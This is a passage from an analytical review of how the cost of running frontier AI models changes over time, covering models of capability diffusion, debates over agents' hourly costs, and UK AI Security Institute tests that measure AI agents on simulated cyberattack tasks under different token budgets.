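Although any given score gets cheaper to reach, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that running the best-scoring model of the day became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, depending on the benchmark. They warn that if this continues, the best performance may be available only to users with large budgets. The rising cost also makes a downloaded model less useful to someone who can't pay for the computing, which is why Ord expects heavy inference to make open-weight models somewhat less important.

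Together, the two trends imply that a user with a fixed budget falls further behind the record, even though the scores they can afford keep rising. Suppose the cost of a record score triples every year and the price of any given score falls tenfold. A user who can just afford today's record could then afford next year's about six months after it is set, and the following year's after nearly a year. If record costs instead rise 18-fold a year and prices fall only fivefold, the wait for next year's record is almost 22 months. Real waits in the first case are probably shorter, because prices fall fastest just after a score first appears.

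### Newer models on the same budget

Newer models can do more on a fixed budget because they need fewer tokens for the same tasks, or because they can do tasks that older models could not do with any number of tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two effects in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Working mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, they compared three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six had the same tools and the same limits, which ranged from 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt.

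They split the improvement into three parts:

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate attempts.
- Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs for the tasks within its reach.
- Reliability is how often it solves those tasks.

Reach improved on all five general benchmarks, and reliability on all but the medical one. Efficiency improved on command-line tasks, software repairs and medical questions, where newer models used fewer tokens, but showed no clear change on FrontierMath or on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. Harder tasks tend to need more tokens, which could hide a gain in efficiency, but the results were similar when McFadyen and colleagues looked only at tasks that every model could solve.

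A small token budget limits models more on some tests than on others. On FrontierMath, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points, though there were only 12 problems and the gain varied a lot between models. The two oldest models stopped improving early, while the later ones generally kept going, so a comparison at 1 million tokens would miss part of the progress between generations. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs, going from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points. McFadyen and colleagues point out that testers need both large budgets, which show what well-funded groups could do, and small ones, which are informative about misuse by people with fewer resources.

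Their limits are in tokens, but METR, the research group that devised the time horizon, ran an experiment that measured spending in dollars. METR (2026) had agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, starting from a record set in March 2026. It estimated from interviews with two regular contributors that people need about $2,500 of labor for each 1% improvement. It then looked for the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people overtake the agent.

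GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their final versions. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The expenditure horizon, the spending level above which a person was better value, ranged from zero to about $3,000 across the models. Computing for the agents' experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, so cheaper tokens alone would have saved little.

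In a review of ways to measure capability, METR (2026) notes that new models seem to make the most difference at high spending, where they achieve scores that were almost impossible for earlier models at any price. If so, a score at one fixed budget is a good summary of a model's capability only for tasks where extra spending soon stops helping.

### Ord on the hourly cost of agents

METR's best-known results leave cost out almost entirely. METR measures a model's time horizon by letting the model work until more tokens no longer help. In December 2025, Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* how much of the growth in time horizons came from higher spending.

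Ord measures hourly cost by dividing the cost of doing a task at the model's 50% time horizon by the length of that horizon in human working time. If a model with a two-hour horizon needs $20 for a two-hour task, its hourly cost is $10, which can be compared directly with a wage. If horizons and task costs both triple, the hourly cost stays the same, but if task costs grow faster than horizons, agents become less competitive with people as they improve.

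METR couldn't simply supply the figures, because its total spending was sometimes just enough to reach a model's best performance and sometimes many times more. Ord instead used a chart METR published with its GPT-5 results that plots each model's time horizon against the money spent per task, and marked two points on each curve.

The sweet spot is where the hourly cost is lowest. Up to that point, 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by more than 10%, and afterward by less. The saturation point is the later point where 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only about 1%, a threshold Ord admits is somewhat arbitrary.

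| | Lower hourly cost | Higher hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 at its sweet spot | $13 where its plateau begins |
| GPT-5 | $13 for 45-minute tasks | $120 for two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 at its sweet spot | $350 at its full 1.5-hour horizon |

A human software engineer on the same chart costs $120 an hour. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spots and the saturation points. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and concludes that practical use will lag further and further behind METR's trend. That would mean the access delay is getting longer.

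Ord doubts some of the data because the OpenAI models looked surprisingly expensive and METR had estimated their prices from those of o1, an older and more expensive model. The true figures might be several times lower. A threefold correction would bring o3's $350 down to about the human wage, and Ord advises against relying on the comparison with human labor at the top of these curves. The chart also covers few models, and Ord did not plot hourly cost against release date or calculate a trend. Some curves jump at the end because the model submitted its answer only when its budget had almost run out.

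### Replies to Ord

Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the burden is real but temporary. Ord's analysis covers only models that were among the best available when they came out, so it can't show how much cheaper the same work becomes later. In Denain's example, o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, but the total was still only about a third as much.

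Denain's result seems to conflict with that of McFadyen and colleagues, who found no clear gain in efficiency on FrontierMath. This is probably because McFadyen and colleagues ran every model at high effort, while Denain compared an old model at high effort with a new one that could reach the same score at lower effort. Someone on a small budget would presumably also turn the effort down.

Denain and Ord disagree less than they seem to. Ord, like Denain, expects the cost of a new ability to fall after a wait, and Denain accepts that the first users may have to pay a lot.

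Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, made a different objection. An agent can cost more to run because it is doing a bigger job, which would also cost more if a person did it, or because it is using more compute relative to what a person would charge. Only the second brings AI closer to being uneconomic. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, but illustrated the argument with invented data.

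Ord replied in the comments that the sweet spots and saturation points can get more expensive per hour even when a new model beats the old one at every budget. Greenblatt answered that METR's curves don't show the best performance possible at each budget, because METR made them by cutting runs off early. An agent that knew it had only $5 might work differently and submit its answer sooner. Ord agreed that this was a good point. The curves therefore probably understate what agents can do on small budgets.

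A longer reply to Ord tests the idea on METR's run data. Its author links to it in the comments under Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, the blog edition of Greenblatt's post. For each model, the author took the solved tasks close in length to the model's 50% time horizon and divided the cost of the successful runs by the cost of human labor. This ratio was typically about 3% for current models and had not risen as horizons grew.

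The critic then calculated an affordable time horizon, which takes three steps:

1. Fit a curve for the probability that the model solves a task, given the task's length. It falls as tasks get longer.
2. Fit a second curve for the probability that a solved task cost less than a cap, such as 1/32 of the human cost.
3. Multiply the two. The affordable 50% time horizon is the longest task for which the result is at least 50%.

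Suppose a model solves 70% of one-hour tasks, and 80% of those successes stay under the cap. It then solves 56% of one-hour tasks under the cap, so they are within its affordable horizon. If it solves 55% of two-hour tasks and 85% of those successes stay under the cap, it solves only 47% under the cap. Two-hour tasks are then within its ordinary time horizon but outside its affordable one.

In METR's data, the affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months with costs capped at 1/4, 1/8 or 1/32 of the human cost, and with no cap. The tightest caps excluded some models, leaving fewer data points to fit.

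Counting only successes makes agents look cheaper than they are. Among tasks of a given length, a model probably succeeds on those that need the least work, and a buyer also pays for the failures. When the critic included failed runs, costs rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but changed little for most other models. The critic also looked at the 80% time horizon, where models solve most of the tasks, and found that costs were still well below human wages. Neither check showed an upward trend, though a failed run doesn't show how much a success would have cost.

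The costs are estimates. For most models, METR's data give only the total number of tokens, and the critic priced each token at the average of the input and output rates. This could well overstate the costs, since agents' tokens are mostly cached input, although the estimates roughly matched the few tasks with known costs.

The critic also argues that Ord's method exaggerates hourly costs. GPT-5 solved tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, yet it needed a limit of more than $10 per task for its measured time horizon to reach that range. This is because METR fits one curve to tasks of all lengths, so a success on a four-hour task raises the whole curve and lengthens the 50% horizon. The spending limit has to be high enough to pay for those long successes, but Ord's method divides that limit by the much shorter horizon. Applied to the critic's data, the method gave hourly costs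 9 to 64 times higher than the median for successful tasks near the horizon. An error that varies this much between models could easily create or hide a trend.

Ord commented on a draft of the reply but may not agree with it. The critic has the stronger case on whether agents are becoming more expensive relative to human workers, with data on more models and on the costs of individual runs. Ord's sweet spots may be less affected by the problem than the saturation points, but they still come from curves that METR made by cutting runs short.

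### A share of wages is not a fixed sum

The critic's result is about whether companies can afford to replace workers, and it doesn't carry over directly to misuse. A cap set as a share of human wages rises with the length of the task. At Ord's figure of $120 an hour, a cap of 1/32 works out as follows:

| Length of task | Cost of human labor | Cap at 1/32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $120 | $3.75 |
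| 10 hours | $1,200 | $37.50 |

If the affordable horizon doubles every three months, it grows 16-fold in a year. Models that could do one-hour tasks under the cap are succeeded by models that can do 16-hour tasks, but the cap per task also rises from $3.75 to $60. The doubling therefore does not show that capability grows as fast for someone who can spend only $3.75 per task.

How far that person falls behind depends on how quickly a given agent task gets cheaper. If the price falls 13-fold a year, the $60 task costs $3.75 about 13 months after it first becomes possible. Going from one-hour to 16-hour tasks would then take 25 months instead of 12, so task length would double about every six months. If the price falls only fivefold a year, it would double about every eight months. These are rough guesses, since the rates of price decline come mostly from exam questions, but either way the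 horizon for a fixed sum would grow quickly.

METR's curves are more relevant to a fixed budget than the critic's ratios, because they show the time horizon a model reaches under a given dollar limit per task. Ord's figures for GPT-5 imply about $10 per task for a 45-minute horizon and $240 for a two-hour one. These estimates are probably too high, for the reasons Ord gives, but the shape of the curve suggests that the last part of a model's horizon costs far more than the first.

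Human wages may not do much to limit what misusers would pay for AI. The critic notes that people might use AI for dangerous or secretive work even if it cost more than human labor. Someone who can't find an expert willing to help with a crime has no cheaper alternative.

Whether a budget is a fixed sum or a share of wages matters mainly for schemes that need many attempts. At 1/32 of the wage, one attempt at a 160-hour job costs at most $600, but 10,000 attempts at a ten-hour job cost up to $375,000.

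## Theoretical models of how capabilities spread as costs fall

When AI gets cheaper, more people can afford a given capability, and the same money buys more capability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model of these two effects to work out who would get dangerous capabilities and in what order. The model covers the cost of training an AI system, and only part of it applies to people who pay for inference.

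### Access and performance effects

The model starts with an investment of i dollars. Hardware price-performance, f_h, turns the money into an amount of computing, b. Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, turns the computing into performance, p. Putting one inside the other gives what Pilz and colleagues call compute investment efficiency, f_c:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b)

f_c(i) = f_a(f_h(i))

As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, f_c rises over time. On a graph of performance against money, the curve shifts left because a given level of performance costs less (the access effect), and up because a given sum buys more performance (the performance effect). As an example of the access effect, training a program to label photographs from the ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

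Both terms come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which applied them to data instead of money. If f(d) is the performance achieved with d units of data, better data efficiency changes it to f(g(d)), where g(d) is always larger than d. Both effects follow if more data always improves performance.

A capability here is a real-world ability that a model gains once its performance, measured directly by something like an error rate, passes some level. Pilz and colleagues follow an imaginary "Capability X" through three groups with different budgets: large compute investors, who spend heavily to push the frontier; secondary actors, such as companies that train models on moderate budgets; and individuals. At first nobody has it. The large investors gain access after one round of efficiency improvements, the secondary actors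 after a second, and individuals after a third. By then the large investors are well past the performance needed for X and may have discovered new capabilities.

As a hypothetical example, suppose training a model with Capability X would cost $1 billion today, and the cost falls tenfold every year. A large investor with $100 million could do it after one year, a secondary actor with $1 million after three, and an individual with $10,000 after five. The large investor would have a head start of two years over the secondary actor and four over the individual.

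From this, Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors will usually meet dangerous capabilities first, that others will follow, and that the time in between is valuable. Developers could use it to warn governments. Governments could tighten controls on the other things a misuser would need, such as synthetic DNA. Defenders could use the strongest models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. These measures depend on the developer noticing the capability, and Pilz and colleagues warn that some capabilities may be discovered only after release. Specialized models might also reach dangerous capabilities without a large investment. Training AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about a thousandth of the computing used to train GPT-3.

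Later data on training broadly fit the model. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analyzed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They attribute 80 to 90% of the best models' performance to the amount of computing used to train them. Efficiency mattered much more below the frontier. The computing that major developers needed to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, fell 50-fold.

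The same data contradict the simplifying assumption that everyone benefits equally from better efficiency. Mertens and colleagues estimate that one developer got about 60 times as much out of its computing as small developers did. Later in their paper, Pilz and colleagues drop both this assumption and the one that budgets stay constant. Both changes lengthen the leaders' head start, because leaders keep some algorithms secret and raise their spending faster than others.

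### When a head start stops helping defenders

A head start gives defenders better models than attackers have, but a better model is not always much more useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, leaving little room for improvement. Near such a ceiling, the access effect continues while the performance effect fades, so smaller actors catch up. Leaders would still reach the capability first, but the performance lead that Pilz and colleagues want them to use for defense would shrink. They might still defend themselves by running many more copies of a model than an attacker could.

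Some fields also favor offense. A very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a somewhat worse one. Defenders can then have better models, more computing and years of warning, and still be unable to stop the harm. Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to restrict the spread of such capabilities from the start, instead of relying on the interval before they become widely available.

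Software is less clear-cut because the same tool can find flaws for attackers to exploit or developers to fix. Tucker and colleagues argue that the net effect depends on the balance between offense and defense, whether attackers' or defenders' abilities grow faster as efficiency improves, and how quickly people adopt defenses, since a head start in finding flaws doesn't protect users who haven't installed the patches.

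### From training costs to inference costs

To apply the model to inference, let i be the money a user spends on one task. Cheaper chips still let a dollar buy more computing, though the amount now also depends on the provider's profit margin. Better models still get more performance from the same computing. The function f_c then becomes S(b, t), the best score that b dollars per task can buy at date t. The access effect is the falling price of a fixed score, and the performance effect is the rise in fixed-cost capability. Price records and benchmark data show both effects, so this part of the model also applies to inference.

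The predicted order in which people get access applies less well to inference. In the model of training costs, an individual with $10,000 has to wait until training costs that much. In reality, as Pilz and colleagues acknowledge, that individual can use someone else's AI model on the day it goes on sale. The remaining barrier is the price of the task, which is usually far lower than the price of training. If the AI model does the task for $10,000, the individual does not have to wait. Someone with $100 needs the task's price to fall a hundredfold, whereas training costs would have to fall ten-million-fold for them to train the model.

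The developer of a closed model can block a request or close an account even when the user can afford the model. This protection ends when an open-weight model reaches the same level of capability, often less than a year later.

Another assumption of the training model is that more money always buys more performance. For inference this is true only up to a point, because every AI model's performance eventually stops improving, however long it runs. So at any given time, some capabilities can't be bought at any price, and a rich user's lead over a poor one is limited by what the best available model can do. A developer with a stronger unreleased model can still be ahead of both.

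A developer pays for training once, but users pay for inference on every attempt. Training costs (or the release of a model's weights) determine who can have a capability, while inference costs determine how often they can use it. Defenders also pay for inference, and often need more of it because they have to check all their software, while an attacker may need only one flaw. Cheaper inference helps both, but we can't tell from the theoretical model which side it helps more.

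### Why small budgets might catch up

Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to stay ahead unless performance hits a ceiling or returns diminish quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns alone are enough to close most of the gap. They use a published scaling law, which predicts a model's loss (how badly it predicts text) from the number of operations C used to train it:

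L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute gets the loss below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in compute, C, removes about 30% of the remaining loss above that floor, so each tenfold increase in spending reduces the loss by less than the one before.

Gundlach and colleagues then compare a "meek" developer, who always spends $1,000, with a leader who starts at $1,000 and spends 3.57 times more each year. Both benefit from chips that give 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year and from algorithms that make computing 2.8 times as effective. The gap in loss after t years is

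ΔL = A × (3.92^t × C₀)^(−α) − A × (14.0^t × C₀)^(−α)

where A is 1070, α is 0.155 and C₀ is the computing that $1,000 bought at the start. The 3.92 is 1.4 × 2.8, and the 14.0 also includes the leader's growing budget. Both terms shrink toward zero, so the gap between them has to close eventually. With these numbers it works out as follows:

| Year | Leader's training budget | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
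| 0 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 3.3 (peak) | $70,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.01 |

The last row shows that the assumptions cannot hold for that long, since $110 trillion is roughly the yearly output of the world economy. This matters little to the argument, because Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap hardly changes if the leader's spending stops growing after five years. The timing is more sensitive to the assumptions, and an older version of the scaling law, with an exponent of 0.057, moves the peak to about year 10. The growth rates have held up well. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth in the cost of frontier training runs at 3.5-fold a year and growth in chip performance per dollar at 1.49-fold.

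In Gundlach and colleagues' inference model, the user catches up with the leader much faster. The user pays a fixed one cent per million tokens and runs the best model available at that price. The affordable model size is assumed to grow 9-fold a year, based on the slowest price decline that Epoch AI found in 2025. Under the scaling law, training compute grows with the square of model size, so 9-fold growth in size corresponds to 81-fold growth in training compute. The user's effective training compute therefore rises by a factor of 9² × 2.8, or 227, a year, while the leader's rises only 14-fold. Eventually the user can afford to run the leader's own model, which closes the gap.

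This result holds even if prices fall by much less than 9-fold. If they fall by a factor of r a year, the user gains on the leader whenever r² × 2.8 is more than 14, or r is above about 2.2. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they may be counting some algorithmic progress twice. Removing the factor of 2.8 raises the threshold for r to 3.7, which is still below the 5- to 13-fold declines measured for the cheapest models. At Zhu's market-wide rate of 1.7, the user would not gain on the leader in either case.

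A bigger weakness is that the model sets its budget per token and covers only direct answers, whereas an agent may need millions of tokens for a job. Gundlach and colleagues reply that inference compute can partly replace training compute, so using more of it should also bring diminishing returns. That is plausible, but it does not establish how quickly the price of a long job falls.

Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence from real models. On MMLU-Pro, the gap between the best models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens and the best models overall had been narrowing. When they compared models by size instead, as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap appeared to stay constant or even grow.

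### Gaps that stay open

In the convergence argument, all models approach the same target, the patterns in human-written text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether the argument holds for models trained with reinforcement learning, which can teach a model things that are not in the text. They also point out that a tiny difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in ability. For example, very few tokens in ordinary text involve arithmetic, but a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict them.

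*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, showed that whether the capability gap closes depends on how capability is measured. It considers two budgets for effective computing, C, that grow exponentially at different rates. A metric is "meek" if the gap between the two budgets' scores approaches zero over time, and "mighty" if it does not. Every metric with an upper limit is meek, including any test scored out of 100%. A metric without a limit is normally meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log C). Hardly anything grows that slowly, since squaring C adds just 0.69 to log(log C).

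The time horizon is mighty, even though success on a task of any fixed length is meek. Suppose a task consists of independent steps and a model fails each one with probability ε. The number of steps it can complete half the time is about 0.69 ÷ ε. Here are two invented models, before and after both become ten times more reliable:

| | Failure rate per step | Success on a 10-step task | Steps completed half the time |
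|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model, before | 1% | 90.4% | 69 |
| Expensive model, before | 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 |
| Cheap model, after | 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 |
| Expensive model, after | 0.01% | 99.9% | 6,930 |

On the 10-step task, the gap shrinks from almost nine percentage points to less than one. Measured in steps, it grows tenfold.

For misuse, the right measure is often whether a model can do a fixed task. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that much of the harm may become possible once a model can reliably reproduce a particular software vulnerability or guide a novice through key steps toward a weapon. It then matters little that richer users have better models. Other quantities, such as the number of targets an attacker can reach or how well an attack adapts to an active defender, have no obvious limit. Similarly, in chess, a cheap smartphone is enough to beat the world champion, but it would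 still lose to a stronger engine.

Fogelson and colleagues extend the result to two users who run equally well-trained models on different inference budgets. The users' test scores still converge because the scores are bounded. Fogelson and colleagues leave open what happens when one user has both a better-trained model and more inference, or spends the larger budget on doing more tasks. A large criminal group would probably be able to do more tasks, and a government could have both advantages.

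*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) challenges the assumption that small developers share fully in algorithmic progress. The researchers trained small language models with and without major innovations. Most of the innovations gave modest gains, which came to less than tenfold in total. The largest gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer that current models use. This gain grew with scale, from about 8-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. The researchers extrapolate that this switch and a better balance between model size and data account for 88% of the progress they could explain up to 2023 (on a logarithmic scale). This extrapolation goes far beyond their experiments, which used models with at most 29 million parameters.

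If they are right, someone training on $1,000 gains much less from new algorithms than the convergence model assumes. Fogelson and colleagues answer that this only makes the leader's effective budget grow faster, which delays but does not prevent convergence on a bounded test. The problem is also smaller for inference, because the user can buy a small model that a large developer has already made efficient.

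### How long the access delay lasts

Convergence in the long run could mean two years or twenty, and Fogelson and colleagues note that gaps on bounded tests can widen before they close. For a single capability with a known price, the delay is easier to calculate. If a task costs C when a model can first do it and the cost falls by a factor of r each year, it costs C ÷ r^T after T years. A budget of B is enough once C ÷ r^T equals B, which gives

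T = ln(C/B) ÷ ln(r)

If C is already less than B, there is no delay. Only the ratio of C to B matters, so a fall from $10,000 to $100 takes as long as the fall from $5,000 to $50 in the earlier example:

| Yearly fall in cost | Cost after six months | Access delay |
|---|---|---|
| 75 times, slowing to 4.7 times over two years | $1,370 | 1.4 years |
| 13 times | $2,770 | 1.8 years |
| 5 times | $4,470 | 2.9 years |
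| 2.07 times | $6,950 | 6.3 years |

The first two rows use the rates from Emberson and Roodman. The third row uses the low end of the range for frontier models, and the fourth uses Zhu's market-wide estimate before its revision.

When the rate changes, the logarithm of the total fall is the sum of the logarithms of the yearly falls. In the first row, ln(r) drops in a straight line from 4.32 to 1.55 over two years. The logarithm of the total fall after T years is therefore 4.32T − 0.69T², which reaches ln(100), or 4.61, at about 1.4 years, when the total fall is 100-fold.

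Fast early declines matter most when the price does not have far to fall. A tenfold drop takes about 7 months on the slowing path and 11 months if the price falls by a constant factor of 13 a year. A thousandfold drop takes about 2.7 years on both, if the slowing path levels off at a factor of 4.7 a year. Someone who can almost afford a new capability may therefore get it much sooner than the average rate implies, while someone with so little money that they need a thousandfold drop gets it no sooner.

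The formula also covers schemes that need many successes. If each success costs C and a scheme needs N of them, the delay is ln(N × C/B) ÷ ln(r). A group with $100,000 that needs 1,000 successes at $10,000 each also needs costs to fall a hundredfold, so it waits as long as the single user with $100.

The rate of price decline is usually the weakest input to a forecast. An error of a factor of two in the starting cost moves the date by only about three months if prices fall 13-fold a year and five months if they fall 5-fold, but choosing between those two rates moves it by more than a year. The rate is uncertain even for a single benchmark. The 90% confidence interval for GPQA Diamond, 2.4-fold to 11.5-fold a year, gives a delay of 1.9 to 5.3 years. The interval for software repairs includes rising prices, in which case the delay would never end. It would also never end if capable agents have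 a minimum size, as Epoch AI suspects, and a model of that size always costs more than $100 to run on the task.

A forecast made on the day a model crosses a threshold should therefore give a range of dates for each budget. Testers can narrow the range fairly quickly by repeating the test with newer, cheaper models. After six months, the $10,000 task would cost about $1,400 on the fastest path in the table and about $7,000 on the slowest, a difference that even a small test should detect. But prices often fall in steps when new models come out, so a single unchanged price after six months would be weak evidence of a long delay.

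## Experiments that vary how much an AI agent may spend on cyber tasks

Most price data come from exam questions, but a cyberattack can take hundreds of steps, so its price may follow a different trend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has directly tested how spending affects performance by giving agents the same hacking tasks with budgets from a few million to 100 million tokens. Agents generally got further with more tokens. But even the larger budgets often cost only tens of dollars, so the tests are weaker evidence about well-funded attackers than the token counts suggest.

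AISI uses two types of test. In a capture-the-flag task, the agent has to find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a weakness in a small, self-contained system. In a cyber range, the agent has to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network, moving from one machine to the next.

### More tokens, more solved tasks

Until late 2025, testers had little reason to pay for long runs because agents lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from mistakes. In early 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular checked whether longer runs still added little. They ran some of their private cyber tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, which they estimated at 10 to 50 times the usual limits. Software condensed the history of each run when it grew too long for the model to take in at once.

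AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after their budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain takes more tokens. For example, if going from 10 million to 20 million tokens adds five points, the next five points take another 20 million tokens, and the five after that take another 40 million.

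These runs were cheap. With the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to $20 for most hard ones, with a few close to $100. If AISI's most expensive run used all its tokens, a million tokens cost at most $1.20, and the 2.5-million-token limit that AISI uses for its long-term trends would cost about $3. A test with that limit is a poor guide to what someone with little money could do, because most people can afford to spend more than that.

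Fifty million tokens may not be enough to show the full effect. McFadyen and colleagues' study includes AISI's capture-the-flag results for ten models, all of which were still improving when they reached the limit. The samples were large enough to show that more tokens help but too small to give precise success rates. AISI also can't say exactly how much of the gain comes from the models and how much from the software that runs them.

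### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI also measures time horizons on its capture-the-flag tasks, using an 80% success rate. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates of completion time for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the horizon at 2.5 million tokens per task doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. Leaving out any single model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did considerably better than the trend predicted.

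With a larger token budget, the horizon is longer and seems to grow faster. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) estimates that the best models' 80% horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, it would double every 2.9 months at the larger one.

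The 14-hour figure is unreliable because the longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Two months earlier, AISI had said that without the 2.5-million-token limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. It had also reported that Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks on every attempt within that limit. That result is hard to reconcile with a 2-hour horizon for the best models, unless the 2 hours comes from a trend line fitted to several models. The evidence that larger budgets lengthen the horizon is much stronger than the evidence on how much they lengthen it.

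Long tasks gain the most from a bigger budget because they need more tokens. AISI took 78 of its own tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, and found the smallest number of tokens with which any agent had solved each one. This number followed a power law:

tokens needed = k × (human time)^a

Here k is a constant, and AISI estimates a at roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 times as many tokens if a is 0.7, and twice as many if a is 1.0. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend.

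AISI also gives rough figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long one and billions for a week's work. These rise faster than the power law predicts. Under that law, if a one-hour task needs 2 million tokens, a 40-hour one should need between 26 million and 80 million. The billions may describe typical runs rather than those that use the fewest tokens, or they may describe much longer projects. AISI mentions a test called MirrorCode, in which a model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild software that would take an engineer weeks. At $1.20 per million tokens, 80 million tokens cost $96 and a billion cost $1,200, so the estimated cost of a long attack depends on which figure is closer.

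Agents are limited by more than tokens. AISI estimates that a budget 20 times larger lengthened the horizon 7-fold, but under the power law the increase would have been at least 20-fold if tokens were the only limit. The number of tokens that a task needs can also fall. McFadyen and colleagues measured efficiency on six benchmarks and found that output tokens fell most from one model generation to the next on the capture-the-flag tasks.

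### A simulated company network

Results from a cyber range called The Last Ones are the closest thing to a record of progress on a full attack at a fixed budget. The range simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, starting after the attacker has gained a foothold. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a multi-step attack scenario. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, one of the newest, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. A gain of that size would take Opus 4.6 to 15.6 steps, close to the 16 that AISI later reported for it at the larger budget.

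Eighteen months of progress multiplied the number of steps by almost six, while using ten times as many tokens multiplied it by 1.6 at most. Waiting for a better model therefore helped far more than spending ten times as much on an old one. This comparison only roughly measures progress at a fixed cost, because the steps are not equally hard and token prices differed between models.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. No model AISI had tested by July could finish the range with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test limited to 10 million would have recorded no full successes.

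A few weeks later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment, and no model had solved it before. On The Last Ones, the first version was still improving at 100 million tokens, but McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer one leveled off before reaching that many. Its average was high by then but still short of the full 32 steps, and more tokens would presumably have raised it little.

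Both ranges are easier to attack than many real networks because they have no active defenders, lack common defensive tools, and don't penalize an agent for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access. Two ranges are also a small sample. A model can get stuck on one early step and score badly for a reason that has little to do with the rest of the attack, as the first version of Mythos Preview did on Cooling Tower.

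### Costs in dollars

AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the costs:

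| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin reports that OpenAI rates both models' hacking ability as "Critical", one of its own capability thresholds, and that AISI sees these results as evidence for that rating.

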